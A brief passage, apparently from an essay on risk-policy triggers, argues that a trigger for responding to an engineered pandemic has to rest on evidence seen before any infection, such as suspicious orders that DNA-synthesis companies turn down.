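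A trigger doesn't help if the catastrophe is the first thing anyone observes. For an engineered pandemic, the trigger would have to be based on evidence available before anyone is infected, such as suspicious orders that DNA-synthesis companies turn down.
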